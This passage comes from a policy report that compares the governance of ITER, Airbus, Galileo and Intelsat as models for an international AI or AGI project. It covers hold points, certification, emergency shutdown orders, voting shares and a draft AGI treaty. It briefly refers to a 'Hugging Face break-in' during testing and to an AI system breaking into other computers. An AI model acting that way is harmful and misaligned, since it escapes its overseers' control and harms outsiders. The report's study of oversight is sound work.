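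A national regulator may also favour a project that its government wants. In April 2026 ASNR granted ITER's request to remove the vessel from the rules for nuclear pressure equipment, and the Council welcomed the savings in time and money. The reasons look sound, since the rules came from conventional nuclear reactors, where pressure is the main load, while magnetic forces dominate in ITER's vessel. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) also kept the requirement that independent inspectors check how ITER makes and welds the vessel. Still, six of the seven members have to rely on a regulator that does not answer to them.

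An AI laboratory could adopt hold points most easily for distinct steps, such as starting a large training run or releasing model weights. Internal deployment happens gradually, so the agreement would have to define when it begins, for example when a model first gains access to the laboratory's own code.

The evidence for approval would also be harder to gather in advance. ITER has the same difficulty because it needs results from early experiments to show that later ones will be safe, so it has proposed to make its safety case in stages. ASN considered this appropriate but warned of an "industrial risk" that ITER could finish the machine and then fail to show that its later phases are safe. Governments can absorb such a loss more easily than private investors, who would have a strong reason to press for approval.

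ITER's finished vessel will weigh about 5,200 tonnes and cannot leave France. A laboratory can copy an AI model within hours to a data centre in another member country, where the host country's licence may not apply. An AI agreement modelled on Article 14 would have to bind the organisation wherever it stores or runs its models, and the other members would have to let the host country's regulator inspect sites on their territory.

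## Airbus: state shareholders and an outside certifier

Unlike CERN and ITER, Airbus sells what it makes. It builds airliners, helicopters and military aircraft. Its shares trade on stock exchanges, and France, Germany and Spain together own about 26% of them. The governments first financed the project directly and have since given up most of their control. Aviation regulators, rather than the governments as owners, have always decided whether an Airbus aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers. Since 2003 the main regulator has been the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

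### From national partners to one company

In 1967 France, West Germany and Britain agreed to study a large short-haul airliner, which was to have 75 orders by 31 July 1968. It missed that target, and Britain withdrew in April 1969. France and West Germany went ahead after West Germany offered to pay up to half the cost if France matched it. The order target worked like one of ITER's hold points, except that the governments that set it could also waive it.

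| Period | Owners | How the owners exercised control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–2000 | French and German partners, 50% each at first; from 1979, 37.9% each, with British Aerospace at 20% and Spain's CASA at 4.2% | By agreement among the partner companies, with government loans for each new aircraft |
| 2000–2013 | A French holding company and Germany's Daimler, about 30% each at first; Spain about 5%; the public most of the rest | A shareholder pact, nominated directors and vetoes |
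| Since 2013 | France and Germany about 11% each, Spain about 4%, the public about 74% | One vote per share, no right to nominate directors |

Airbus began in December 1970 as a French "economic interest grouping", a form in which companies work together but stay separate. Members of such a grouping can choose their own voting rules, and each is liable for all of the grouping's debts. The Airbus partners kept their factories and sold parts to the joint venture, so they were both owners and suppliers. They hid their costs from one another and charged as much as they could.

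Governments helped pay for new aircraft with launch loans, which the manufacturer repaid from sales, so a government lost money if an aircraft sold badly. A government could influence whether a new aircraft went ahead by refusing to lend, but the loan gave it no say in judging whether the finished aircraft was safe.

In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into a single company, EADS, which owned 80% of Airbus. EADS bought the remaining 20% in 2006 from BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor. The French state pooled its shares with those of the Lagardère group to match Daimler's holding. For the first seven years, EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role. The French and German governments held vetoes over management decisions, according to FlightGlobal, and as late as 2012 the governments and their proxies owned more than half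 of the shares.

The German government had power over EADS before it owned shares directly. In 2012 EADS and BAE Systems planned a US$45 billion merger, which they would not complete without the agreement of the British, French and German governments. The German government stopped it, according to Connectivity Business' *EADS reveals significant changes in state shareholder structure and governance* (2012). German public bodies then had only an indirect interest, through a consortium that owned 7.44% of EADS. Berlin got its first direct stake in the reform that followed, according to DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012).

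### What the 2013 reform took away

On 5 December 2012, EADS announced a reform that ended the pact of 2000 (EADS, 2012). France and Germany agreed to hold about 12% each and Spain about 4%, while Daimler and Lagardère became free to sell. No shareholder or group of directors would have a veto. Tom Enders, the chief executive, said that only the board and the executive team would now decide on strategy and industrial projects. The reform took effect in April 2013, days after a shareholder vote.

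No shareholder may now hold more than 15% of Airbus, alone or in concert with others, but the rule exempts the three governments' existing combined holding. The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, lists France with 13.48% of the capital but 29.31% of the votes in its register entry for that April, *The French Government*, probably because the entry counts the votes of all three governments acting together. If their combined votes had reached 30%, Dutch law would have required them to bid for the whole company.

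Airbus has up to twelve directors, none of whom may be a serving civil servant. The board proposes candidates to the shareholders. Most decisions need a simple majority, but eight directors must agree to replace the chief executive, move the headquarters or commit more than €800 million to a new programme, according to Airbus' *Governance Information 2020* (2020). Airbus' *Powers* also reserves for the board any measure involving "an abnormal level of risk", which needs only a simple majority. An AI developer could copy that clause to bring a dangerous training run before its board, but unless "abnormal" were defined, managers would decide for themselves when to ask.

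The governments kept a strong hold over the company's articles of association. Changing them takes at least two-thirds of the votes cast, according to Airbus' *Annual General Meetings*. The three governments had 26.01% of all votes at the end of 2020, so together they can block a change whenever shareholders cast fewer than 78% of the votes. They can always block the few changes that need a 75% majority. Under their 2013 agreement, which Airbus' *Registration Document 2020* (2021) summarises, all three vote against a change to the articles unless France and Germany both support it. Either France or Germany can therefore use the votes of all three to oppose a change, even though neither has a formal veto.

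### The rights France and Germany kept over defence

Airbus also makes missiles and other military equipment, and France and Germany kept rights over this work that other shareholders lack. Airbus keeps the most sensitive activities in separate subsidiaries, one for each country. Each government can approve or reject three outside directors of its own subsidiary, but cannot propose or appoint them. Two of the three must also sit on the main Airbus board. Four of the main board's twelve directors therefore need a government's approval, but those four cannot block a decision that all of the other eight support.

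The remaining rights mostly concern who owns the business and where it operates. If an outsider acquires more than 15% of Airbus, or if Airbus considers selling its ballistic missile business, France has a veto and then an option to buy that business. Germany can buy the sensitive activities if Airbus wants to sell them outside the company or the country, move them abroad or give them up. In February 2021, Spain obtained a narrower right to buy its own sensitive assets.

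These reserved matters in an otherwise ordinary company were enough for governments that could control the use of weapons in other ways. Airbus cannot export a missile without a licence, and its main customers for missiles are governments. An AI project that copied the clauses would protect itself against a foreign takeover, but not against most of the risks of deployment. Publishing a model's weights involves no sale of shares or relocation of a factory, so it would not trigger any of these rights, even though a foreign rival could have the model the same day.

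### Who lets an aircraft fly

The Airbus board decides whether to build a new aircraft, and the regulator, EASA, decides whether it may enter service. In 2019 the board reviewed the launch of the A321XLR, a long-range airliner. EASA then set special fire-protection requirements for a fuel tank built into the fuselage, and Airbus had to change the design. EASA certified the aircraft in July 2024, and it entered service about a year later than first planned. The three governments had no vote on the matter as shareholders.

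A manufacturer seeking a type certificate, which approves a design, first agrees with EASA on the rules that apply and how it will show that the aircraft meets them. It then supplies calculations and the results of laboratory and flight tests, and EASA checks the evidence and witnesses some of the tests. In 2006 a wing of the A380, Airbus's largest airliner, broke in a test at 1.45 times the greatest load expected in service. The rule required 1.5, so Airbus had to strengthen the wing.

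The certificate covers only the design. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it, and the airline needs a licence to operate. Even a prototype needs a permit before its first test flight. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the prototype permit, which would have mattered most in the Hugging Face break-in because it happened during testing.

EASA can also order repairs after an aircraft has entered service. In November 2025 Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on its A320 family. The same day EASA issued an emergency directive that barred affected aircraft from carrying passengers until airlines had fixed them. The directive affected about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, and airlines finished nearly all the work within days. National authorities can ground the aircraft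 on their own registers, and a country can close its airspace to an aircraft type.

France, Germany and Spain have seats on EASA's management board, as do the other member states, but the agency's director may not take instructions from any government on certification. This independence matters because a certifier can grow too close to the company it checks. The American regulator, the FAA, delegated much of its work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Having several regulators limited the damage from the FAA's mistake. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, Europe followed a day later and the United States acted last.

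### The A400M

The A400M, a military transport, is a harder case because the same governments were shareholders, customers and regulators. In 2003 OCCAR, an agency through which European governments buy weapons together, ordered 180 aircraft for seven countries, including France, Germany and Spain. As customers, the governments influenced the design in ways their shares would not have allowed. After political pressure, Airbus chose a new engine from a European consortium over a cheaper Canadian one. The aircraft ran years late, and in 2010 the customers agreed to put in another €3.5 billion.

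The A400M needed both civil and military approval. EASA issued a civil type certificate in March 2013, covering the aircraft as a transport plane. The customers' military authorities had to approve the military functions, such as dropping paratroopers and refuelling other aircraft in flight. France accepted its first A400M in August 2013, before most of these functions were ready, and Airbus was still adding them and refitting delivered aircraft in 2019. An AI laboratory could release a model in the same way, approving ordinary uses first and withholding dangerous abilities until a separate authority had tested them.

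On 9 May 2015 a new A400M, built for Turkey, crashed near Seville on its first test flight, killing four of the six people on board. Technicians installing software had accidentally erased data that the engine computers needed, and three of the four engines stopped responding properly to the crew.

EASA had certified the design but could not ground the fleet, because EU law leaves military aircraft to national governments. OCCAR managed the purchase and had no authority over flights either. Britain, Germany, Turkey and Malaysia suspended flying, while France continued essential missions. Spain, where Airbus assembles the aircraft, barred test flights of newly built ones. Airbus still flew one of its development aircraft from Toulouse to Seville three days after the crash. On 19 May the company told all operators to check the engine computers. Spain, Britain and Turkey lifted their restrictions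 in June.

The same could happen if each partner in an AI project ran its own copy of a jointly built model. One government could stop using its copy after an accident while the others carried on. Partners who want a single decision would have to either agree in advance that one body can suspend every copy or keep the model on computers that this body controls.

The certifier's involvement also did not guarantee that anyone would act on early warnings. Spanish investigators later found that Airbus and EASA had received a warning about a similar software weakness in late 2014, months before the crash.

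### Who answers after an accident

Ordinary courts can try Airbus, which has none of the immunities that CERN and ITER enjoy, but a case can take many years. An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. French investigators charged Airbus with involuntary manslaughter in 2011. A Paris court dismissed the criminal charges in 2023 but upheld some civil claims, and the prosecutor appealed. The appeal court held a full retrial in autumn 2025, more than sixteen years after the crash, with a verdict due in May 2026, according to Airbus' *Financial Statements 2025*.

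A state can also enforce the law against a company it partly owns. In January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations by French, British and American authorities. More than half went to France, then its largest shareholder. The French prosecutors' case did not depend on the finance ministry, which manages the state's shares. Governments held 26% of Airbus, so private investors bore most of the loss. If a government owned most of an AI laboratory, it would bear most of any fine it imposed.

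### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aircraft certification depends on records that AI does not yet have. For large aircraft, EASA requires that any system failure that would cause a crash be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived the figure from accidents. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Assuming that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, each can be allowed one-hundredth of that rate:

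10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody can do this calculation for a frontier model, because there is no long-run accident rate to start from and no agreed list of ways a model can fail. Developers mostly set their own danger thresholds, so a regulator that issued licences would first have to decide what standard a model must meet.

Aviation regulators have no reliable way to estimate how likely an undiscovered software bug is, so they check how carefully the manufacturer wrote, reviewed and tested the code, with stricter demands where a bug could cause a crash. This approach may be a better model for AI than the billion-hour rule, although it works less well for a system whose behaviour comes from training and which no engineer can review line by line.

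A type certificate also applies to a fixed design, and a significant change needs a new approval. An AI developer may alter a model several times a year, and its customers connect it to tools that the developer never tested. The certifier would have to decide within weeks which changes count as a new design, whereas the A321XLR took five years from launch to certificate. Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" in Europe would therefore have to build a certifier as well as a company, and aviation's certifier took decades to develop.

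## Galileo: a failed concession and a board that approves satellite launches

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, moved toward public control, while the governments behind Airbus began with a great deal of control and gradually became minority shareholders. The EU wanted private companies to pay for most of Galileo and run it, but the talks failed in 2007 and the EU now owns the system. A board on which every member state has a vote must approve every satellite launch, and in a crisis the EU's foreign policy chief can give orders about the service within hours.

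Galileo is Europe's counterpart to the American GPS. Its satellites broadcast precise time signals that phones, ships and aircraft use to work out their position. Most of the signals are free to everyone, but one encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, is only for users that governments authorise, such as police and armed forces. Galileo's signals could guide missiles as well as ambulances, so governments have security reasons to care who can change them or switch them off.

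### A private operator for a public system

In November 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the public sector develop and test the first satellites. A private company would then build the rest and operate the system under a concession, a contract letting it earn money from users. The Commission expected Galileo to need no subsidies from 2007. In March 2002 the member states' ministers agreed to seek at least two-thirds of the cost of deployment (launching all thirty satellites) from private investors, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009).

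The Commission and the European Space Agency (ESA), a separate organisation with its own member states, set up the Galileo Joint Undertaking to choose the company and supervise development. Some European plans for shared AI laboratories would use the same legal form. The two founders had equal votes on its board, which made every decision by consensus. ESA was also the contractor developing the satellites, so the Joint Undertaking had to supervise one of its own members. In practice ESA worked under its own rules, without that supervision.

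### Why the talks collapsed

The Joint Undertaking issued its first tender documents in April 2004, less than eight months after it started work. It had never negotiated a concession and did not bring in outside advisers until September. The bids contained no firm prices, and the Joint Undertaking could not choose between the two remaining groups of companies. In May 2005 the groups offered to merge, and it agreed, which left one bidder. The Commission had never estimated what Galileo would cost if the public sector bought it outright, so the negotiators had no price to compare with the bidder's.

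Member states then stopped the process for the second half of 2005 because they disagreed about which companies should belong to the merged group and which countries would get the control centres and headquarters. A former European commissioner mediated a settlement in December. It provided for two identical control centres instead of one main centre and a backup, with partners based in Germany and Italy sharing the work. The European Court of Auditors put the cost of the delay and the settlement at €103 million.

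Negotiations began in January 2006 and ran into three risks that the companies did not want to carry:

- **Market risk.** GPS was free, nobody had settled how Galileo would make money, and any revenue was years away.
- **Design risk.** ESA had designed the system, but the company would be responsible if it performed badly.
- **Liability to third parties.** No specific legal or insurance model existed for compensating the victims of a Galileo failure.

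The nearest comparable partnership was Skynet, a British military communications system. Unlike Galileo, it had a proven record, lower technical risk and a steady customer in the Ministry of Defence. The Commission had identified several of the difficulties in advance but had not worked out whether they made the deal unrealistic.

The quarrel over sites probably did less damage than these risks. It delayed the programme by four and a half months, but the companies would have had the same objections to the contract even if the governments had agreed at once. Early in 2007 the Commission and the agency that had replaced the Joint Undertaking cancelled the talks. Later that year the member states decided to pay for deployment entirely from the EU budget.

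In 2000 the Commission estimated that defining, developing and deploying Galileo would cost €3.33 billion, including €1.8 billion of public money. The updated estimate in the auditors' report was €5.58 billion, all of it public. About €1.5 billion of the €3.78 billion increase in public funding replaced the missing private money, and the rest covered the project's higher cost. Commercial operation should have started in 2008, but Galileo has provided services only since December 2016, according to *The EU Space Programme in Action* (Giannopapa, 2026), a presentation by an official of the EU's space agency.

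The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission, ESA, the Joint Undertaking and the member states had all influenced the main decisions on Galileo, but none had taken full responsibility for them. In its official statements, the Joint Undertaking never questioned whether a concession was feasible, and each year it moved the deadline back by twelve months. Member states that relied on these statements did not know enough to demand a change. After the report came out, a Commission spokesman acknowledged the delays and overruns and said that "in hindsight things could always be done better", Solar Daily reported.

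An AI project could easily recreate the design risk. If a public laboratory trained a model and a private company ran it for customers, the company would be responsible for faults in a model it had not built and might not be able to inspect fully. The market risk would probably be smaller, since companies already sell access to AI models. But a new public model would have to compete with open-weight models that are free to download, much as Galileo had to compete with GPS.

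### Who does what now

The European Union's Regulation 2021/696 sets out the present division of work, which is much clearer than the one the auditors criticised.

| Body | Role in Galileo |
| --- | --- |
| European Union | Owns the satellites, ground stations and most other assets that the programme creates |
| European Commission | Has overall responsibility, sets priorities and supervises the other bodies |
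| ESA | Develops new satellites and parts of the ground system, and tests them |
| EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) | Operates the system and monitors its security |
| Member states | Protect the ground sites on their territory and vote on EUSPA's two boards |
| Companies | Supply equipment and services under contract |

The Administrative Board, one of EUSPA's two boards, oversees the agency's budget and management. It has one representative from each member state and three from the European Commission, according to EUSPA's *Annual accounts of the European Union Agency for the Space Programme 2025*. EUSPA cannot adopt its yearly work programme without the Commission's support, except for the part on security approvals. In 2026 the Commission proposed a new founding law for EUSPA that would mostly keep its current operating rules.

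Companies no longer carry the risks they refused in 2006. Under the regulation, the EU provides Galileo's services "without any express or implied warranty" of accuracy or reliability, though other binding laws still apply. A shipping company that relied on a wrong Galileo position would therefore have no EU warranty to enforce.

### How the member states approve a launch

In 2004 a security board added requirements to Galileo that the original budget had left out. They cost an estimated €120 million, and the developers had to deal with 1,000 requests for changes. Since 2010 a Security Accreditation Board has set the conditions for approval. Accreditation is a formal decision that a system is secure enough to use, given the risks that remain.

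The board has one voting member from each of the 27 EU countries. The Commission and the High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief) each send a non-voting member. ESA and EUSPA staff who work on other matters may attend as observers. EUSPA's *Rules of Procedure of the European Union Space Programme Security Accreditation Board* (2025) let company representatives attend only for matters in a separate secure communications programme that directly concern them. The rules presume that these representatives have a conflict of interest.

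The board first adopts a strategy that sets out what needs approval, on what conditions and when. National authorities then assess the sites in their own countries. Specialists carry out audits and simulated cyberattacks and report on the remaining risks, and the Commission informs the board how a planned decision would affect the programme. The board can then discuss the decision in three stages, first with everyone present, then among the member states alone, and finally with everyone again. The chair signs the decision and sends it to the Commission.

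The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, approving a launch takes a qualified majority, which means at least fifteen countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen countries can block a launch, and so can four if they have more than 35% of the population, but no government can do it alone. A split board keeps the satellite on the ground, whereas a split CERN Council would have let the collider start, because the Council needed a majority to delay it.

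The chair can also circulate a proposal and treat it as adopted if no member state objects in writing by a deadline. One reasoned objection stops this procedure. The chair probably uses it often, because the board makes about 200 decisions a year, according to EUSPA's page *EU Space SAB*, but has to hold only three ordinary meetings.

The board authorises a satellite's launch and, separately, its entry into operation. It also authorises ground stations, new services and the companies that make receivers for the encrypted signal. Nobody can bring a satellite back from orbit, but its operators can keep it out of service until the board authorises its use. After an open-weight release of an AI model, there would be no second approval to withhold.

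The 2024 launches involved a different body at each step. The cancellation of two Russian Soyuz launches and delays to Europe's Ariane 6 rocket had forced the EU to look for alternatives, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2709* (2024). ESA proposed SpaceX's Falcon 9, and the Commission approved it and set aside €180 million, SpaceNews reported. The board authorised both Falcon 9 launches from Cape Canaveral, according to SMG Conferences, an events company. The EU also needed an agreement with the United States on protecting the satellites' secrets. Agence Europe's *Launch of Galileo satellites, Parliament gives go-ahead to EU-US security agreement* (2024) reports that the European Parliament consented to it by 582 votes to 16 on 19 September, days after the last of the four satellites had launched. A vote against the agreement would have come too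 late to protect anything on board.

### How far the board is from the programme's managers

The board belongs to EUSPA, which operates Galileo, so its independence depends on rules inside the agency. It must decide independently of the Commission, the agency's executive director and the Administrative Board. Its staff report to its chair, who has the main powers to recruit and assess them, and they may not do other work for the agency. The board writes its own part of the agency's work programme, which the Administrative Board must include unchanged.

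The European Union's regulation also has weak points. The board must consider how a security measure would affect costs and schedules, and its timetable "shall not hamper" that of the work programme. If someone interferes with the board and the agency cannot resolve the matter, the Commission, which runs the programme, investigates. Members must declare their jobs, investments and other personal interests, but the form does not cover a government's wish to protect its own space industry, a wish strong enough to stop the programme in 2005.

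The French nuclear regulator is more independent of ITER than this board is of Galileo, since it belongs to neither the project nor the Council of members. But it is the regulator of a single country, while every EU country has a vote on Galileo's board. An AI project with many member states might accept a board like Galileo's more readily than it would accept one partner's national regulator.

### Orders within hours

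The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/698* (2021) sets out a separate procedure for when a signal already in service becomes dangerous and the board's approval is little help. It applies when the system threatens the security of the EU or a member state, for example because an enemy is using it to guide weapons. It also applies when someone threatens the system itself.

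Member states, the Commission and EUSPA must immediately report such a threat to the High Representative, who informs the Council of member states' ministers. The High Representative proposes instructions, with an assessment of their likely effects, and the Council must approve them unanimously. The instructions go to EUSPA, which runs a round-the-clock security monitoring centre for Galileo. Because EUSPA is the only operator, one order covers the whole system, whereas each country decided separately whether to ground its A400Ms.

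Because a decision may be needed within a few hours, the High Representative can issue provisional instructions alone, or have the head official of the EU's diplomatic service issue them. The High Representative must inform the Council and the Commission at once. The Council then confirms, changes or revokes the instructions as soon as possible, and they expire after four weeks at the latest.

| | Planned approval | Emergency order |
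| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | National security specialists on the board | The Council, or the High Representative provisionally |
| Votes needed | Consensus or, failing that, a qualified majority | All member states; none for a provisional order |
| Usual notice | Twenty days before a meeting, or seven if urgent | Possibly a few hours |
| If nobody decides | The satellite stays on the ground | The service continues |

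A single government cannot block a provisional order, and if revoking one also takes unanimity, it cannot end one early. But because extending the order beyond four weeks requires unanimity in the Council, a single government could prevent the extension. The decision does not specify whether the High Representative could issue the same order again after it expires.

A few hours would be a slow response to an AI system that was breaking into other computers. OpenAI expects its staff to pause within thirty minutes if they cannot rule out a serious breach. The High Representative reviews the Galileo procedures after a yearly exercise, and they can include instructions written in advance, which would save time. An AI project could go further and let its operators carry out such instructions before anyone at the political level had responded.

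### Has anyone refused a launch or given an emergency order?

In 2025 the board approved Galileo's first launch on Ariane 6, the entry into operation of two satellites launched in 2024, and a service that lets receivers check that a signal is genuine. It gave only interim approval to a hub for secure government communications. The board's chair, Philippe Bertrand, described no outright refusal in the annual report for that year (EUSPA, 2026).

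The board came closest to a refusal with EGNOS, a companion system that makes satellite navigation more accurate over Europe, notably for aircraft. At the end of 2025 the board found that "the threats, the risks and the mitigations remain to be further consolidated". The Commission was willing to resubmit its request for approval when circumstances allowed. Applicants who expect to lose can withdraw or wait, so a board with real power may still rarely vote against anything.

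The same report contains evidence that the board is more reluctant to interrupt a service than to delay one. In 2025 the board was still waiting for the programme to resolve problems from a 2023 cybersecurity audit, and it urged the Commission to fix a "structural problem" affecting development and operations. But it renewed the authorisation for Galileo's existing services. That may have been right, since billions of devices use the signals, but a company whose AI model has many customers would make the same argument.

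Outsiders would find a refusal by the board harder to detect than the one at ITER, because the French regulator's letter is public, while the board sends its decisions to the Commission and can meet in secret. It is even harder to tell whether anyone has used the emergency power, which has existed in some form since 2004. The 2021 decision refers to "experience acquired" under the previous version, which could mean exercises or a real crisis. Giannopapa describes the procedure without mentioning any use of it. Governments would have good reasons to keep such an order secret, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that nobody has given one.

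## Intelsat and the proposals to build advanced AI on its model

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, gave one member a majority of the votes from the start, whereas no EU country can impose a Galileo launch on the others. It was also a business that carried telephone calls and television between continents and paid its investors a return. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, have proposed it as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work.

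### A private company with 61% of the votes

In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T told regulators that it planned its own satellite system, which would probably have served mainly the traffic between rich countries. The US government wanted a system that also reached poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, and Comsat was formed under it as a privately owned corporation on 1 February 1963 (COMSAT, 1978). Telecommunications companies held half its shares and the public held the other half. Each group had six of the fifteen directors, and the US President appointed the other three, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

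The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) contains the two linked agreements that founded Intelsat on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the first. Each government could sign the second, which covered money and management, or choose a telecommunications body to sign instead. The Postmaster General signed for Britain, a telephone company for Japan, and Comsat for the United States. National law determined how far a government could direct the body it had chosen, so the agreements did not settle whether the US government could tell Comsat how to vote.

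Each signatory had a quota that fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The quotas reflected expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each and Canada 3.75%, and fourteen others shared the rest. New members would reduce everyone's quota, but only up to a combined 17%, so Comsat's could never fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6%. (The Forethought report puts the American share at 60.1%, but that figure would have allowed it to fall to 49.9%.)

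Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone, provided that members with another 8.5 points attended the meeting. Fourteen reserved matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 points. At the original quotas, Britain and France together had enough points, while France and West Germany had only 12.2.

The European members could block a reserved matter by voting together, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them. But for the first global system, the requirement for decisions on satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches dropped to 8.5 points after sixty days. If the United States and those three countries wanted a launch, Europe could therefore delay it by sixty days but not stop it.

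Comsat also managed the system. It recommended the type of satellite, drafted the budget, chose the contractors and operated the satellites. Comsat cast most of the votes on the committee of signatories, which approved contracts above $500,000 and the programme of launches.

The other members had some protection against this conflict of interest. Comsat had to give any committee member the information they needed to do their job, and technicians nominated by the members could help assess designs. Comsat's fee as manager was a reserved matter. Even so, Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed, and the committee had to honour that contract.

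Most of the committee's decisions were unanimous. This could be because Comsat adjusted its plans to suit the allies, or because the allies saw little point in opposing Comsat when it held 61% of the votes.

Intelsat's signatories were not liable to one another if a satellite failed. That was reasonable because they bore most of the loss themselves, but an AI failure could do most of its damage to people outside the project, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

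### How the partners cut the American vote

The United States got such favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The 1964 agreements set a goal of having permanent arrangements by the start of 1970, but talks opened only in 1969 and the new treaty took effect in February 1973. The interim rules applied until then, so the American majority lasted three years longer than planned. The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), divided the committee's powers among several bodies.

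| Body | Members | Votes | Main powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | Treaty changes, advice on general policy, confirming the Director General |
| Meeting of Signatories | Governments or the bodies they chose | One each | General rules on access, capacity and charges |
| Board of Governors | About twenty larger investors or groups, plus up to five regional groups | By use of the system, up to 40% each | Building and running the system, budgets, contracts |
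| Director General and staff | Employees | None | Daily management |

The board could pass a substantive decision with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors regardless of their share of the votes. The United States, with 40% of the votes, could no longer pass or block a decision alone. It needed at least three other governors to pass one by the first method. It could defeat the first method by itself, but could defeat the second only if three other governors also withheld their support. Comsat stayed on as a contractor for up to six years, under the board and then the Director General.

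The founders had wanted a single global system, but the new treaty could not enforce one. A member planning a rival international system had to consult the Assembly, which could only make recommendations. The treaty did not cover systems used solely for national security. Regional rivals grew in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also weakened America's political reasons for supporting Intelsat, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

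### Why Intelsat rather than CERN

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that AGI would be a general-purpose commercial technology, so CERN and the wartime Manhattan Project are poor guides to governing it. Through Intelsat, governments jointly built something both profitable and strategically important. Intelsat went from an American law to a signed agreement in two years and reached every inhabited continent five years later.

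The United States could have built a satellite system alone, since it had the technical lead and Comsat raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share offering. It chose a joint project because a system imposed by one country would have reflected poorly on American leadership, and because other countries would have to build or permit ground stations. The Forethought report concludes from this history that a joint project should start with a few allies, use weighted votes with a higher threshold for important decisions, and leave the hardest questions to a later treaty.

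A joint project can also influence which technology gets built. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat instead used satellites that stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. Hadshar and MacAskill think an AI project could similarly favour safe and useful applications over dangerous ones.

The report acknowledges that AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which would make governments reluctant to share it. Governments also know less about building AI than they knew about satellites, because private companies do most of it. On the other hand, the United States depends more on its allies now, since it needs chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The report leaves open whether a joint project is desirable at all, and whether anyone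 could enforce its rules against a member that had gained a decisive lead.

In 1964 allies could accept weak terms in Intelsat and wait for better ones because the parties expected the American lead to shrink. That lesson may not carry over to AGI. If AGI made its owner much stronger within a few years, the United States would have less reason to give up its majority at the second negotiation, and the allies would have less to bargain with.

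### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill turned the idea into a plan and a plain-English treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founders so that China can more easily join later as an ordinary member.

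The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", including non-members that had not trained very large models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

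Under the draft, members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with members.

Under the draft, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and all others need a simple majority. With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every simple-majority vote. The major decisions include release but not the start of a training run.

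| Decision | What the draft requires | Could the US decide alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the company that develops the models | Two-thirds | No |
| Start one of the project's own training runs | Not listed, so apparently a simple majority | Yes |
| Allow a member to train a very large model outside the project | Not listed, so apparently a simple majority | Yes |
| Continue after a warning sign | Compliance with a safety policy that needs two-thirds to adopt | Unclear |
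| Use a model inside the project | Two-thirds if this counts as deploying it | Unclear |
| Release a model to users, or publish its weights | Two-thirds | No |
| Withdraw a model | Not listed, so apparently a simple majority | Yes, and the others could not force it |

The 1964 agreements gave the smaller partners more say over what to build than the AI draft would. Choosing a type of satellite, approving a budget and placing a large contract were all reserved matters, so allied votes counted long before a launch. Under the AI draft, allies would have a say over the choice of company but no say over its training runs unless the safety policy gave them one. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that an early veto would matter most for those runs. Adding the start of any training run above an agreed size to the draft's list of major decisions would close most of the gap.

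The draft also lacks some provisions that treaties usually include. Unlike Intelsat's agreement, it does not name a manager, and it does not specify who proposes a release. It has no rules on leaving, settling disputes or compensating victims, and no procedure for stopping a model in an emergency. The permanent arrangements are due within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner, but the draft does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline.

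Another proposal, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), addresses part of this. It recommends an internal audit body that goes beyond ordinary government oversight, and a team, separate from the people managing the risks, that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also prepare responses to the theft of a model, the discovery of an unacceptable risk or an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures would not give the other members a vote, but would let them learn about a danger during training rather than at the release meeting.

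### Who holds the computers and the weights

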